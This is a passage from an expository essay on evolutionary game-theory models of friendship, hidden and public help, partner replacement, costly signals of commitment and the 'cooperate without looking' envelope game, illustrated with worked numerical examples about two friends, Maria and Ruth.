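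With w at 0.3, the average relationship lasts less than a round and a half. The help in this example also protects the partner only from the ordinary risk of the round, which limits its value. Since w + Δw cannot exceed 1, Δw cannot exceed 1 − w, so the left side of the inequality cannot exceed b − c, the profit from a single round. This is because saving a partner mostly postpones the loss when partners are often lost, and removes little risk when they are seldom lost.

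A crisis is different, because it puts a usually secure relationship at risk. Barclay notes that the same inequality applies when help prevents a fall in the partner's chances instead of raising them above their usual level. Suppose Maria and Ruth's friendship normally has a 0.95 chance of continuing from one round to the next. Ruth's illness lowers this to 0.35 for one round, and Maria's help would bring it back to 0.95. Δw is again 0.6, but V is now 40, so saving Ruth is worth 24 units to Maria if nobody could replace her. Hidden help that used up 1 unit would leave Maria better off unless f were above about 0.96. If it used up 12 units, she would be better off only if f were below one half.

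### When other people are watching

Now suppose that both the partner and the third party see what the helper does. Barclay does not assume that they will always hold a refusal against her. Instead, d is the probability that they treat a failure to help as a defection. If they do, both refuse to cooperate with her from then on, and she gets nothing. If they don't, everything continues as before. The expected payoffs are:

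Not helping: (1 − d)[wV + (1 − w)fV]

Helping: (w + Δw)V + (1 − w − Δw)fV − a

The payoff for helping is the same as when the help was secret, so being seen matters only because it makes refusing more dangerous. Observed help pays when

[(1 − f)Δw + d(w + (1 − w)f)](b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

The part with (1 − f)Δw is the stake, as before. The part that begins with d comes from reputation. Without reputation, a person who refuses to help would still have a partner with probability w + (1 − w)f, either because the old partner survives anyway or because the third party replaces the old partner. With probability d, she loses that partner too. The reputation part can never be negative, so in the model people always have at least as much reason to help when they are seen as when they are not.

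The chance of finding a replacement, f, now appears twice. It reduces the stake, because the old partner matters less. It also makes reputation more valuable, because the onlooker is more likely to be the next partner.

Reputation can make helping worthwhile when a = 1, c = 1 and w = 0.3 as before, but b = 2, Δw = 0.3 and d = 1, so that V is about 1.43. Anyone seen refusing gets 0, so observed help pays if 0.6V + 0.4fV is greater than 1. With no replacement available (f = 0), helping brings 0.86 at a cost of 1, so it is better to refuse even in front of witnesses. Observed help starts to pay once f passes 0.25, and at f = 0.8 the helper gains 0.31 units overall. She gains because, although her partner still has a 40% chance of not surviving the round, an onlooker who saw her try to help will probably become her new partner.

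Secret help would never be worthwhile in this example, because it could bring at most 0.3V, or 0.43 units, for a cost of 1. With the larger values of b and Δw in the table above, help that everyone sees and judges would be worthwhile at every value of f. The examples need different numbers because observed help becomes worthwhile much more easily than secret help.

Being able to replace a partner does not always encourage visible help, however. It does so only if

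d > Δw/(1 − w),

where the right side is the share of the partner's risk that the help removes. In the example with b = 2, the help removes 43% of the risk, so onlookers must hold a refusal against people at least 43% of the time. In the example with b = 3, the help removes 86% of it, and onlookers must be much less forgiving. When help is very likely to save the partner, the helper will probably keep her and not need the onlooker, so an easy replacement mainly makes the partner less worth saving. Visible help therefore gets the most encouragement where relationships are short and people judge refusals harshly. The encouragement is stronger still if a helper can keep the old partner and gain the onlooker as well.

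Barclay's main conclusions also held in versions of the model where the replacement might be a defector, where someone who had refused to help could win back her reputation, and where observers noticed help only some of the time.

If this is right, much of the kindness in a place where it is easy to make new friends could depend on an audience. Maria might bring flowers to the hospital, where Ruth and their friends can see them, and leave the rent unpaid. Barclay points out that this makes the banker's paradox worse, since people will help in public but switch partners when help is really needed. The model also predicts that people will help discreetly less often in countries where they change friends easily, and Barclay finds tentative support for this in surveys. Pleasant and Barclay have tested the effect of replacement partners in laboratory games.

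The model also suggests a way to test the usual explanation of anonymous kindness, which is that people evolved to care about reputation and are kind in private in case somebody finds out. If reputation were the only reason, hidden help should tend to rise along with visible help when partners become easier to replace, because being caught not helping would do a person more harm. If people also respond to their stake in a partner, hidden help can fall while visible help rises. An experiment that varied only the supply of replacements could distinguish the two explanations.

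### Why other models find that choice is good for cooperation

Barclay's result about hidden help seems to contradict a well-established finding. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated a large population in which each individual inherited two traits that stayed fixed for life: how much effort it put into benefiting its partner, and the least effort it would accept in return. An individual whose partner fell short left to look for another, although searching put it at a disadvantage.

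The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* explains that leaving a partner is worthwhile only if there are better partners to find and enough time to benefit from them. When both conditions hold, selection makes individuals choosier. Lazy individuals are then at a disadvantage because they keep losing partners and having to find new ones. Choosiness and effort therefore increase together, even from an uncooperative start. How far they increase depends heavily on how much individuals differ, because there would be no reason to search if everyone were equally generous.

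Later models with different assumptions give similar results. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), individuals could choose partners with a good record of helping others. Cooperation settled at about 88%, and roughly half the population was choosy. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), players knew nothing about a new partner's past but could leave after any round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% across the range of benefits and relationship lengths simulated. That figure depends on the range chosen, but cooperation was never lower with the option than without it.

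The option to leave a partner can help cooperation, which is surprising because it also lets cheats escape punishment. Graser and colleagues found that the advantage came partly from sorting. Cooperators who find each other stay together, while defectors keep returning to the pool of people looking for partners, where they mostly meet other defectors. Leaving also gives populations another way out of universal defection.

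None of this contradicts Barclay. In these simulations, partners or onlookers respond to the help, and Barclay also usually expects partner choice to increase help of this kind. The models of McNamara and Graser and their colleagues have no trait for protecting a partner in secret. In Graser's simulations, for instance, pairs break up at random, at a fixed rate that nothing a player does for her partner can change. A model like this cannot show whether people with plenty of alternatives would stop protecting the partners they have.

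Graser's results suggest one reason why a stake might survive when potential partners are plentiful. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a cheat could defect once, leave, and do the same to the next person. The stable cooperative strategies therefore begin each relationship with one or more rounds of mutual defection, and start cooperating only with partners who stay. This makes a new partner less valuable than an old one, because the early rounds bring nothing. Barclay makes a similar point about friendships and romances that develop slowly.

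To extend the formula, suppose that a new friendship produces no benefits for its first n rounds. It is then worth wⁿV at the start, so an established friend is worth (1 − wⁿ)V more than a new one, even if a willing replacement is always available. With b − c = 2 and w = 0.9, an established friend is worth 20 units. That is 2 units more than a new friend if the delay is one round, and about 8 more if it is five. Someone who takes a long time to get close to people therefore has good reason to look after the friends she already has, however many friendly strangers she meets.

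### What the model leaves out

As in Tooby and Cosmides's account, the stake is in the partner's ability to keep providing benefits, not in her having children. Maria may even lose if Ruth has another child and is too busy to see her. Barclay therefore finds the term "fitness interdependence" slightly misleading, since fitness includes reproduction. In Roberts's rule, Maria would have a different s for each kind of benefit she could give Ruth, and some would be zero. Partnerships that last for several generations might be an exception, but the model does not cover them.

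In the basic model, all cooperative partners are also equally good. If they differ, the value of saving a partner depends on how much better she is than whoever would replace her. Suppose Maria's present partner is worth 10 units and the alternative only 2. Even if Maria were certain to get the alternative, she would still have a stake of 8 units in her partner. But suppose the alternative is worth 16 and she has a 0.8 chance of getting it if her present partner disappears. Then losing the partner would bring her an expected 12.8 units in place of 10, and she should not save the partner even if doing so required no sacrifice. Barclay accepts this implication and says that one might even benefit from a poor partner's death if it made switching easier. Someone in this position would presumably leave if they were free to, so the problem is most serious for people who are tied to a bad partner.

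A more serious difficulty for friends like Ruth is that the model assumes a partner who survives the dangerous round recovers fully, so her value returns to (b − c)/(1 − w). That is reasonable for someone pulled out of a river, but less so for someone recovering from cancer. Suppose Ruth's illness permanently reduces the chance of another round from 0.95 to 0.8 and the benefit she gives per round from 3 to 2, while Maria still gives up 1 per round to help her. Ruth's value to Maria then falls from 40 to 5, which would justify only one eighth of the sacrifice. The model can therefore explain help that restores a friend better than it can explain care for one who will always be frail, unless much of the friend's value lies in things the illness leaves intact, such as her company or her judgement.

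Finally, the model assumes that the partners already cooperate. It assigns no value to an uncooperative partner, so it cannot explain why two strangers would start helping each other. Reciprocity also remains part of the relationship when the model explains secret help. Ruth will never repay the rent, but part of what Maria preserves by paying it is an exchange of favours that either would stop if the other did.

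Carter (2023), in *Reciprocity versus pseudo-reciprocity*, argues that researchers should stop treating the two as alternatives. Keeping a partner alive can simultaneously increase her willingness to return help, her ability to do so, and the by-product benefits of having her around. For any relationship, Carter would ask how far the help depends on what the partner does and, separately, how much the helper gains simply from the partner's survival. In Barclay's model, the everyday favours depend entirely on the partner's cooperation, while the secret rescue depends on it only indirectly, because a partner who had stopped cooperating would not be worth saving.

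It is less clear how much help a stake in a partner could produce without reciprocity. In the simulations in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* (Leimar and Bshary, 2024), very little helping evolved between partners who could not reciprocate.

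## How can anyone tell a committed friend from a fair-weather one?

Ruth needs to know how much Maria values her when making decisions such as whether to lend Maria money or leave her children with Maria for a week. Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that Ruth can learn little from how Maria behaves in good times. Asking Maria is no better, since a committed friend and a fair-weather one would give the same answer.

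*Cooperating to show that you care* points out two further difficulties. Stakes can be one-sided, so Ruth cannot judge Maria's attachment by her own. They also change, for example when someone is about to leave town or has a baby, so Ruth has to keep revising her estimate.

Psychologists use the welfare trade-off ratio to measure how much weight a person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. If Maria's ratio towards Ruth is 0.5, she will help whenever Ruth gains more than twice what Maria gives up. The ratio should roughly follow Maria's stake in Ruth, but Ruth cannot directly observe the ratio or the stake.

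### Emotions in place of a contract

The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1988 that emotions help to solve this problem. *The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) sets out his argument, which starts with renting a flat. A landlord would like to evict a tenant as soon as somebody offers more rent, and a tenant would like to move as soon as a cheaper flat comes up. If both were free to do so, neither could rely on the other for long enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. A lease prevents this by making it expensive to leave.

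Frank thought that love, like a lease, can keep people from leaving when a better option appears. In his example, a woman who married her husband only because he was the best man available would leave if the actor Tom Selleck bought the house next door. If she loves her husband, there is a reasonable chance that she will stay. Her love may be a disadvantage to her once Selleck moves in, but without it her husband might have foreseen that she would leave and never married her. The same reasoning applies to Maria if her affection would keep her with Ruth when an easier friend came along.

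This works only if Ruth can tell real affection from an imitation. Someone who could display the warmth without feeling it would win Ruth's trust and still be free to leave. Frank's answer, as Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, is that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to fake, people would stop relying on them as signals, and faking them would bring no benefit. This is a good argument that any signals people still rely on must be fairly hard to copy. But it does not show that affection is one of them, and some confidence tricksters fake it successfully.

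*Emotions as strategic signals* raises a different objection. Frank claimed that emotions can support cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. The article rejects the game theory behind this claim and concludes that emotions can secure commitment only in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other will. These players need to reassure each other, but need not bind themselves to act against their own interests.

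More recent models do not depend on anyone reading faces. In these models, people show that they care by giving something up.

### Why Martu hunters give meat away

Among the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, many women hunt small animals. *Cooperating to show that you care* describes how a group travels to a cooking hearth, scatters to hunt and gather for several hours, and returns to cook. Each hunter divides her catch with her hunting partner and then hands out meat until everyone present has roughly the same amount. Good hunters therefore give away a much larger proportion of their catch than poor ones, but get no extra meat in return.

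One explanation is that generous hunters find better hunting partners, and they do tend to pair up with one another. The women themselves say this is only part of the reason. They speak of *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust that come from living in a close, supportive group. A woman can then leave her children with a friend while she hunts, or count on the friend to collect enough firewood for both of them. Barclay and colleagues used a model to work out when giving something away could justify this kind of trust.

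The model has two stages. In the first, a helper can give up c to give the recipient a benefit of b. In the second, the recipient decides whether to trust the helper. If she does not, both get P. If she does and the helper honours her trust, both get R, which is greater than P. If the helper betrays her, the helper gets T and the recipient gets S.

The helper's stake in the recipient is s, as in Roberts's rule, but here s can range from 1, when the two do well or badly together, to −1, when one gains whatever the other loses. The recipient does not know the value of s.

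It is easiest to start from the last decision. A helper whom the recipient trusts gets R + sR if she repays the trust and T + sS if she betrays it. She will therefore repay it if

s > (T − R)/(R − S).

Now suppose that the recipient trusts only people who have helped her. Helping is an honest signal if it is worthwhile for those who would repay her trust and not for those who would betray it:

s₁(b + R − P) + (R − P) > c > s₂(b + S − P) + (T − P).

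Here s₁ is the stake of a trustworthy helper and s₂ that of an untrustworthy one. The left side is the most a trustworthy helper would give up, which is her own gain from being trusted plus her share in everything the recipient gains. The right side is the most an untrustworthy one would give up.

For example, suppose a mother is deciding whether to leave her child with a camp-mate, who might go to sleep instead of watching the child. Let R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −1, so that anyone with a stake above 0.25 will watch the child. Before the mother decides, the camp-mate can give her some meat that is worth 1 unit to the mother and 1.6 to the camp-mate. The camp-mate's payoffs, including her stake in the mother, are:

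| | Friend (stake of 0.5) | Opportunist (no stake) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meat, is not trusted | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the meat, watches the child | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gives the meat, goes to sleep | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The friend does best by giving the mother the meat and watching the child, while the opportunist does best by keeping the meat. The mother can therefore trust a camp-mate who gives it to her. If the giver lost only 0.5 by giving the meat away, the opportunist would gain by giving it and then going to sleep instead of watching the child, so the mother could not use the gift to tell a friend from an opportunist.

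The meat is worth less to the mother than to the friend who gives it up. If trust were not at issue, a friend with a stake of 0.5 would give up at most 0.5 units to provide a benefit of 1, but she would give up as much as 2 to win the mother's trust. In the model, a gift can be an honest signal even when it has no value to the recipient. This distinguishes signalling from an exchange of favours, because the recipient owes nothing for a useless gift but can still learn something from it. However, the recipient must notice the gift, so signalling cannot explain why Maria would pay Ruth's rent in secret.

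The helper and the recipient need not meet again after the second stage, as long as the helper has some other reason to care what happens to the recipient. For example, villagers have a stake in the soldiers who go off to fight invaders, even if the soldiers never return.

Enemies can be harder to deter than people who are indifferent. If the mother would lose 2 units from neglect instead of 1, an enemy with a stake of −1 would give up as much as 2.5 units of meat for the chance to neglect the child. A gift large enough to rule out this enemy would be worthwhile only for friends with a stake above 0.75.

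With the original numbers, the mother would trust the camp-mate without any gift if her own stake in the camp-mate were above two thirds, because she would value the camp-mate's gain from a betrayal more than her own loss. If the two women always valued each other equally, the 1.6-unit gift would therefore be useful only when their stakes were between 0.3 and about 0.67, since the camp-mate would not give it at a lower stake.

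### Which kinds of trust call for a signal?

Child-minding is a prisoner's dilemma in this example, but trust can involve other games:

| Game | Does the helper gain by betraying trust? | Is being betrayed worse than not trusting? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes (T > R) | Yes (S < P) | Watching a child |
| Snowdrift game | Yes (T > R) | No (S > P) | Gathering firewood |
| Stag hunt | No (T < R) | Yes (S < P) | Keeping to the plan in an ambush |
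| Harmony game | No (T < R) | No (S > P) | Putting out a village fire |

Gathering firewood is a snowdrift game because a hunter whose friend has gathered none is still better off gathering some herself than going without a fire.

If nobody gains from anyone else's losses, signalling is favoured only in the prisoner's dilemma. The helper has no reason to betray the recipient in the stag hunt, the recipient has nothing to lose by trusting the helper in the snowdrift game, and both are true in the harmony game. If some people do gain from others' losses, signalling can occur in all four games, but it is least likely in the snowdrift game, where betrayal does so little harm that even helpers who care somewhat about the recipient are tempted. A gift large enough to deter them would usually be more than trustworthy helpers were willing to give.

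The model therefore predicts that people will make greater sacrifices when being generous in places where they often move between groups and have to live alongside rivals. It may also explain why Martu women are more likely than men to give up a lot when they share small animals. The women often rely on one another for child-minding and heavy chores, while the men cooperate mainly in hunting kangaroo, where a partner has less to gain by letting the other down. But Barclay and colleagues built the model with the Martu in mind, so the Martu case illustrates the model but doesn't test it. To test it, researchers would have to measure the women's stakes in one another separately from their generosity, and then check whether the more generous women were better at watching the children.

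### Why unconditional commitment can be a stronger signal

The camp-mate is tempted to exploit the mother's trust. *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (Quillien, 2020) shows that relationships can also fail when neither person wants to exploit the other, simply because each fears being left.

In the model, two players each decide whether to stay or leave. If both stay, each gets v, the value of the relationship to them. Each player's v is a random number between 0 and 1 that only that player knows. A player who leaves gets L, the value of going elsewhere. A player who stays when the other leaves gets nothing.

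Suppose that L is 0.3 and that players begin by staying whenever v is above 0.3. Then 70% of them stay, so staying is worth only 0.7v on average, and it beats leaving only if v is above 0.43. If everyone adopts this higher threshold, only 57% stay, and the threshold has to rise again, to 0.53. It keeps rising, to 0.63 and 0.81, until everyone leaves, even two people who each value the relationship at 0.9. This collapse happens whenever L is above 0.25.

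Quillien then adds an earlier stage in which each player can sacrifice c to give the other a gift, before knowing whether the other will do the same. Someone who is going to leave gets L whatever her partner does, so only players who might stay can benefit from influencing their partners with a gift.

Such a gift could mean either "I will stay if you also gave me something" or "I will stay whatever you did." Quillien calls these conditional and unconditional commitment. Players could have any threshold for giving, for staying after receiving a gift and for staying without one, but only these two signalling conventions were stable. With L = 0.3 and c = 0.05, the formulas give these results:

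| | Conditional commitment | Unconditional commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Players give if v is above | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Share of players who give | 62% | 33% |
| A player who gave nothing but received a gift | leaves | stays if v is above 0.3 |
| Share of pairs who stay together | 38% | 35% |
| The convention is stable if | L < 1 − 2√c | L < (1 − c)/2 |

Without gifts, none of these pairs would stay together. An unconditional gift shows that the giver values the relationship more, because she takes a bigger risk. If her partner leaves, she loses the gift and gets nothing from the relationship. A conditional giver who receives no gift can still leave and collect L. The unconditional gift is also more useful to the recipient, who knows that the giver will stay even if she gave nothing herself.

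Which convention is stable depends on what gifts cost and what leaving is worth. If gifts cost 0.05 and leaving is worth 0.5, only conditional commitment is stable. If gifts cost 0.3, only unconditional commitment can be stable, and only if leaving is worth less than 0.35.

Quillien also simulated populations of 300 players over 25,000 generations, starting with players who never gave anything and always left. Conditional commitment tended to evolve when gifts required little sacrifice, and unconditional commitment when they required a lot. Players could also send signals that required no sacrifice, but when L was above a quarter, players very rarely stayed with a partner who sent only these. Players who intend to leave lose nothing by sending such a signal, so over the generations it stops being evidence that the sender will stay.

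The difference between the conventions could matter a great deal in a crisis. If Maria's commitment were conditional, Ruth would have to show hers in return, which may be impossible from a hospital bed. But Quillien's players decide only once whether to stay, while friends may have many chances to leave. A gift shows what the relationship is worth to Maria now, and Ruth's illness could change that. Quillien suggests that people may therefore need to renew their signals from time to time.

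As in Barclay's model, the signal does not have to benefit anyone. Quillien suggests that people still use kindness as the signal because recipients pay more attention to things that affect them, and because givers already have an interest in keeping their partners alive and healthy.

### Friendship as mutual insurance

An informal online essay, *Friendship is transactional, unconditional friendship is insurance*, describes unconditional commitment as a bargain in which each friend insures the other against losing whatever made them attractive as a friend. For example, two people become friends because they enjoy playing basketball together. If one breaks a leg, or can never play again, the other remains their friend and expects the same in return. According to the essay, people expect more of this loyalty from friends of many years than from friends of a few weeks, and they don't have to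 think of it consciously as insurance.

This explains well what each friend stands to gain, but not why either would help when the other needs it. Courts can force an insurance company to pay, but nobody can force Maria to nurse Ruth. If Maria stays only because she expects Ruth to do the same for her one day, this is direct reciprocity with a long delay. Delayed reciprocity would not explain the essay's example of people who care for senile, bedridden partners. The essay also suggests that attachment makes people stay, but then the insurance is only as reliable as the attachment, which the other person still has to judge.

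### When is it worth finding out?

Judging other people takes time and attention, and trusting everyone or no one might work just as well. *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2023) models populations in which T and S varied from one encounter to the next. Some individuals always cooperated, some always defected, and the rest gave up some of their payoff to learn something about each encounter before deciding. Each population had 60 members, with 20 of each type at the start, so each type would have had a one-in-three chance of taking over if selection had favoured none of them.

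When encounters varied a lot, selection favoured individuals who checked how far the two players' interests coincided, provided that checking reduced their payoff only slightly. When encounters varied little, checking could evolve only if the reduction was negligible. With wide variation and a reduction of 0.1, selection favoured individuals who checked in 65% of the range of average games. They generally made cooperation more common, even when the average encounter was a prisoner's dilemma.

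Individuals who instead identified the type of game, and cooperated only if cooperating was best whatever the other player did, had an advantage in 56% of the range. They often made cooperation less common where the average encounter was a stag hunt, because they refused to cooperate whenever they would have needed to rely on the other player.

*Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies* (Syme and Balliet, 2024) argues that human social life has varied enough for such abilities to evolve. It cites an estimate that a male hunter-gatherer interacts with about 300 other males, and a male chimpanzee with about 21. More partners probably means more varied relationships, but the figures do not measure how much people's stakes in one another differ.

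Ruth's task is harder than the one in Colnaghi's model, where individuals never made mistakes and each encounter was the same for both players. Ruth has to work out how much a particular person values her, and that person may be trying to mislead her.

### Does love hold when better partners are available?

Gelbart and colleagues tested Frank's theory on couples. They argue that if love evolved to stop people from pursuing alternative partners, it should not weaken when those alternatives are good. If it did, it would fail when it was most needed.

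Participants described their ideal partner, their actual partner and themselves. The researchers then calculated what share of the potential partners in the sample fitted each participant's ideal less well than the actual partner did. A high share means that the partner would be hard to improve on. In all four samples, these people reported more love:

| Participants | Association with love, in standard deviations |
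|---|---|
| 382 people in 191 American couples | 0.21 |
| 1,044 people in 522 American couples | 0.19 |
| 332 people in 166 American couples, surveyed twice, a year apart | 0.11 (change in the partner's standing) |
| 8,805 people in 44 countries | 0.21 |

The association was fairly weak but positive in every country. People in love may see their partners too favourably, but this cannot explain the whole result. When the researchers used the partners' ratings of their own traits, the association was still 0.13 in the first sample and 0.09 in the second.

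Gelbart and colleagues also tested whether love protects people's satisfaction with their relationship when they have good alternatives. They found some evidence for this in their first study, but the effect was no longer significant when they used the partners' own ratings, and they did not find it in the next two studies.

One hypothesis is that love works by discouraging other people from pursuing the person in love. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, Liu Yuchen publicly proposed with a ring from a company that sells each customer only one in a lifetime. Everyone else knows that they can never get such a ring from him, which makes it harder for him to leave his partner for one of them.

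To test this idea, researchers asked 253 single people about 23 acts, such as writing someone a song. One group judged how strongly each act showed that one person, Alex, loved another, Taylor. A second group judged how each act would affect their attraction to someone who did it for Taylor, and a third judged how it would affect their interest in pursuing that person. The more strongly an act indicated love, the less people wanted to pursue whoever did it, with a correlation of −0.91 across the acts.

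These results count against the idea that love is blind to alternatives. Frank could still be partly right, because love might weaken when better partners are available but keep people together longer than self-interest would. Gelbart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people led to feel love for their partner were better at suppressing thoughts of an attractive alternative.

The American couples had been together for a median of 13 to 40 years, so the studies provide little evidence about how love works early in a relationship. The year-long study also excluded couples who separated. The single participants may have lost interest in people who performed loving acts simply because those people seemed to have partners already.

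The findings fit the view that people are more attached to partners in whom they have a greater stake, since people loved their partners more when those partners would be harder to replace. It is less clear that discouraging rivals would help friends, because friends seldom promise to be exclusive. Discouraging rivals would matter most if the alliance hypothesis is right and people want their friends to rank them first.

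### How observers judge public and secret help

A signal is useful only if people interpret it correctly. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) reports four studies, with a total of 1,882 participants, of how people judge helpers' motives. In the three main studies, American adults compared six helpers. Each had helped either a relative or a stranger, and had helped anonymously, publicly or with only the recipient knowing. Participants judged how likely each helper was to have wanted to do the right thing, to be thought a good person, to show the recipient that they cared, or to strengthen the relationship.

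In the first study, 199 participants also rated the motives themselves on a scale from 1 (extremely morally bad) to 6 (extremely morally good). Doing the right thing scored 5.44, showing care 5.14, strengthening the relationship 4.55 and wanting to look good 3.23. Across the studies, participants saw helpers as slightly more moral when they thought the helpers wanted to show care (a correlation of 0.20). Seeing helpers as wanting to strengthen the relationship was almost unrelated to how moral they seemed (−0.03).

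Participants thought anonymous helpers were the most likely to have helped because it was the right thing to do. They were more likely to think that people who helped relatives wanted to show care or strengthen the relationship, especially when only the recipient knew about the help. In those cases, they attributed about half of the decision to help to such motives. The studies did not include friends, and the participants were outside observers choosing from a list of motives, so Ruth might judge Maria differently.

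If Ruth judges as they did, help that only she knows about will be the clearest sign that Maria cares about the friendship. If the whole ward can see Maria's flowers, she might have given them partly to look good to others. Help that Maria hides even from Ruth might impress Ruth most, but it cannot reassure her until she learns of it. If Ruth later discovers that Maria paid her rent, that will be better evidence than the flowers, provided she is sure Maria did not mean her to find out.

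## Why would selection build a motive to care instead of a habit of calculating?

The models so far would still work if Maria did not care about Ruth at all. Once a month she could estimate her stake in Ruth and what she would lose by nursing her for another month, and stay only if the stake was larger. Real friends do not seem to do this, and most people would think less of a friend who did. But if helping Ruth benefits Maria, it is not obvious why selection would favour caring about Ruth over caring about that benefit.

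O'Connor's warning applies here, since many different motives could produce the same behaviour. But *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* argues that the psychology behind a behaviour often affects whether the behaviour can last. This is clearest when one person's motives change what another person does.

### How caring about a partner can pay

Economists long treated preferences as fixed, but *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of models in which they evolve. People in these models do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but how many descendants they leave depends only on their material payoffs. Someone who values a friend's payoff will sometimes give up part of her own, so the preference can spread only if it also brings her some material gain.

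*Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) found that selection can favour altruistic preferences when people's efforts are strategic complements, meaning that each person has reason to do more when the other does more. It favours selfish preferences when the efforts are substitutes, so that each has reason to do less when the other does more.

Suppose that Maria and Ruth run their bakery again, and that Maria puts in effort x and Ruth effort y. Their payoffs are:

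Maria's payoff = x(4 + ⅔y − x)

Ruth's payoff = y(4 + ⅔x − y)

The ⅔ makes the efforts complements, because bread sells better when someone is also making good cakes. If Maria is selfish, her best effort is 2 + y/3. If she values each unit of Ruth's payoff at half a unit of her own, it is 2 + y/2. Once each woman is doing the best she can by her own preferences, given what the other does, the material payoffs are as follows, with Maria's first:

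| | Ruth cares | Ruth is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Maria cares | 10.67, 10.67 | 9.12, 10.24 |
| Maria is selfish | 10.24, 9.12 | 9, 9 |

Maria earns more by caring, whether her partner is selfish or caring. Two selfish partners put in 3 units each. If Maria cares, she puts in 3.6, which makes it worthwhile for a selfish Ruth to raise her own effort to 3.2. If Ruth had stayed at 3, Maria would have earned only 8.64. Ruth works harder for her own benefit, not to return a favour, so this is closer to Connor's pseudo-reciprocity than to direct reciprocity.

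People can care too much. If Ruth cares and Maria values Ruth's payoff as highly as her own, Maria works so hard that she earns only 10. In this example the stable weight is one half, which means that nobody whose partner has that weight can do better with a different one. If we replace ⅔ with another number k between 0 and 1, the stable weight is k/(2 − k), so people should care more about partners whose efforts add more to their own.

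Now suppose the two women fish in the same small pond, so that each catches less when the other fishes more. With −⅔ in place of ⅔, two selfish women earn 2.25 each. If Maria cares and holds back, a selfish Ruth fishes more, and Maria earns 2.08 while Ruth earns 2.56. If both cared, they would each earn 2.37, which is more than two selfish women earn, but a selfish woman would still do better than a caring one against either kind of partner.

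A sick friend fits neither example very well. While Ruth is too ill to get out of bed, she cannot work harder in response to Maria's care. This explanation therefore works only if the motive evolves in ordinary friendship, where friends respond to each other, and then persists when one of them falls ill.

### Does Ruth need to know that Maria cares?

The usual objection to these models is that people in them can see each other's preferences. If Ruth cannot tell that Maria cares, she may assume that Maria is selfish and put in 3 units herself, which leaves Maria 0.36 units worse off for caring. If Maria puts in 3.6 units whether or not Ruth recognises her motive, Ruth would have to recognise it and respond at least three quarters of the time for Maria to benefit from caring, and someone who only seemed to care would do even better.

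People are not very good at reading the motives of strangers. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that a short conversation was not enough for people to tell who would later defect against them. Old friends know much more about each other, but they also had to choose each other at some point.

But Ruth may not need to read Maria's mind if she can respond to what Maria does. *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues, 2009) presents a model with two time scales. During an interaction, individuals pursue their objectives by adjusting their behaviour to each other until it settles. Over generations, selection changes the objectives according to the payoffs they lead to. In this model, a wish to increase the partner's payoff could evolve between unrelated individuals.

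The same thing can happen in the bakery, and Ruth only has to notice how hard Maria works. Both women start at 3 units, and each adjusts to what she last saw the other do. Maria, who cares, goes up to 3.5. Ruth responds with 3.17, Maria with 3.58 and Ruth with 3.19. Maria soon settles at 3.6 and Ruth at 3.2.

But if Ruth responds only to effort, a selfish Maria could work harder on purpose. With perfect foresight she would choose about 3.43 units and earn 9.14, slightly more than the 9.12 she would earn by caring. She would have to know how Ruth was going to react, and keep up her effort even though she could gain a little on any given day by dropping to 3.05. If Ruth cares, a selfish Maria with perfect foresight could earn at most 10.67, which is what a caring Maria gets. So caring does about as well here as very good calculation, and it doesn't require Maria to predict anything.

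Preferences that are not purely selfish can also evolve when nobody can observe them, provided that similar people tend to meet. The stable preference is a mixture of self-interest and a wish to do whatever would work best if everyone did it. The weight on that wish equals the degree to which similar people tend to meet. This could apply to friends who choose each other for their similarity. But it would make Maria a person of principle more than a devoted friend, because she would do the same for anyone in Ruth's position.

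### Why people trust those who do not count the cost

Most people would rather have a friend who immediately agrees to help them through an illness than one who first asks how long the treatment will take. Trivers argued in 1971 that we should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because they may cheat next time if they calculate that cheating would benefit them. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) turned this idea into a model called the envelope game.

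In each round, Maria receives an envelope containing the size of her temptation to let Ruth down. She chooses whether to open it, and then whether to help. Ruth sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If Ruth continues, there is another round with probability w.

When Maria helps, she gets a and Ruth gets b. When Maria does not help, Ruth gets d, which is negative, and Maria gets t₁ if the temptation is small, which has probability p, or t₂ if it is large. Both t₁ and t₂ are greater than a. A fair-weather friend, who helps only when the temptation is small, is worse for Ruth than no friend, so pb + (1 − p)d is below zero.

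Helping without looking is stable, if Ruth leaves anyone who looks, when

a/(1 − w) ≥ pt₁ + (1 − p)t₂.

The left side is what Maria can expect from a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If Ruth tolerates looking and leaves only when Maria fails to help, helping is stable only when

a/(1 − w) ≥ t₂,

because the relationship must then be worth more than the largest temptation.

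For example, let a = b = 1, w = 0.8, t₁ = 2, t₂ = 12, p = 0.8 and d = −5. The relationship is worth 5 to Maria, which is more than the average temptation of 4 but much less than the largest, 12.

| Ruth's rule | Maria's best response | Maria's total | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave if Maria looks | Help without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Leave only if Maria fails to help | Look, and help when the temptation is small | 8.9 | −0.6 |

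Ruth therefore needs a friend who does not look. She has reason to leave Maria for looking, even if Maria then helped and Ruth has lost nothing so far. If Maria keeps looking, she will sooner or later find 12 in the envelope and refuse to help. As long as there is some chance that Maria will look, Ruth does better by paying attention to whether she does.

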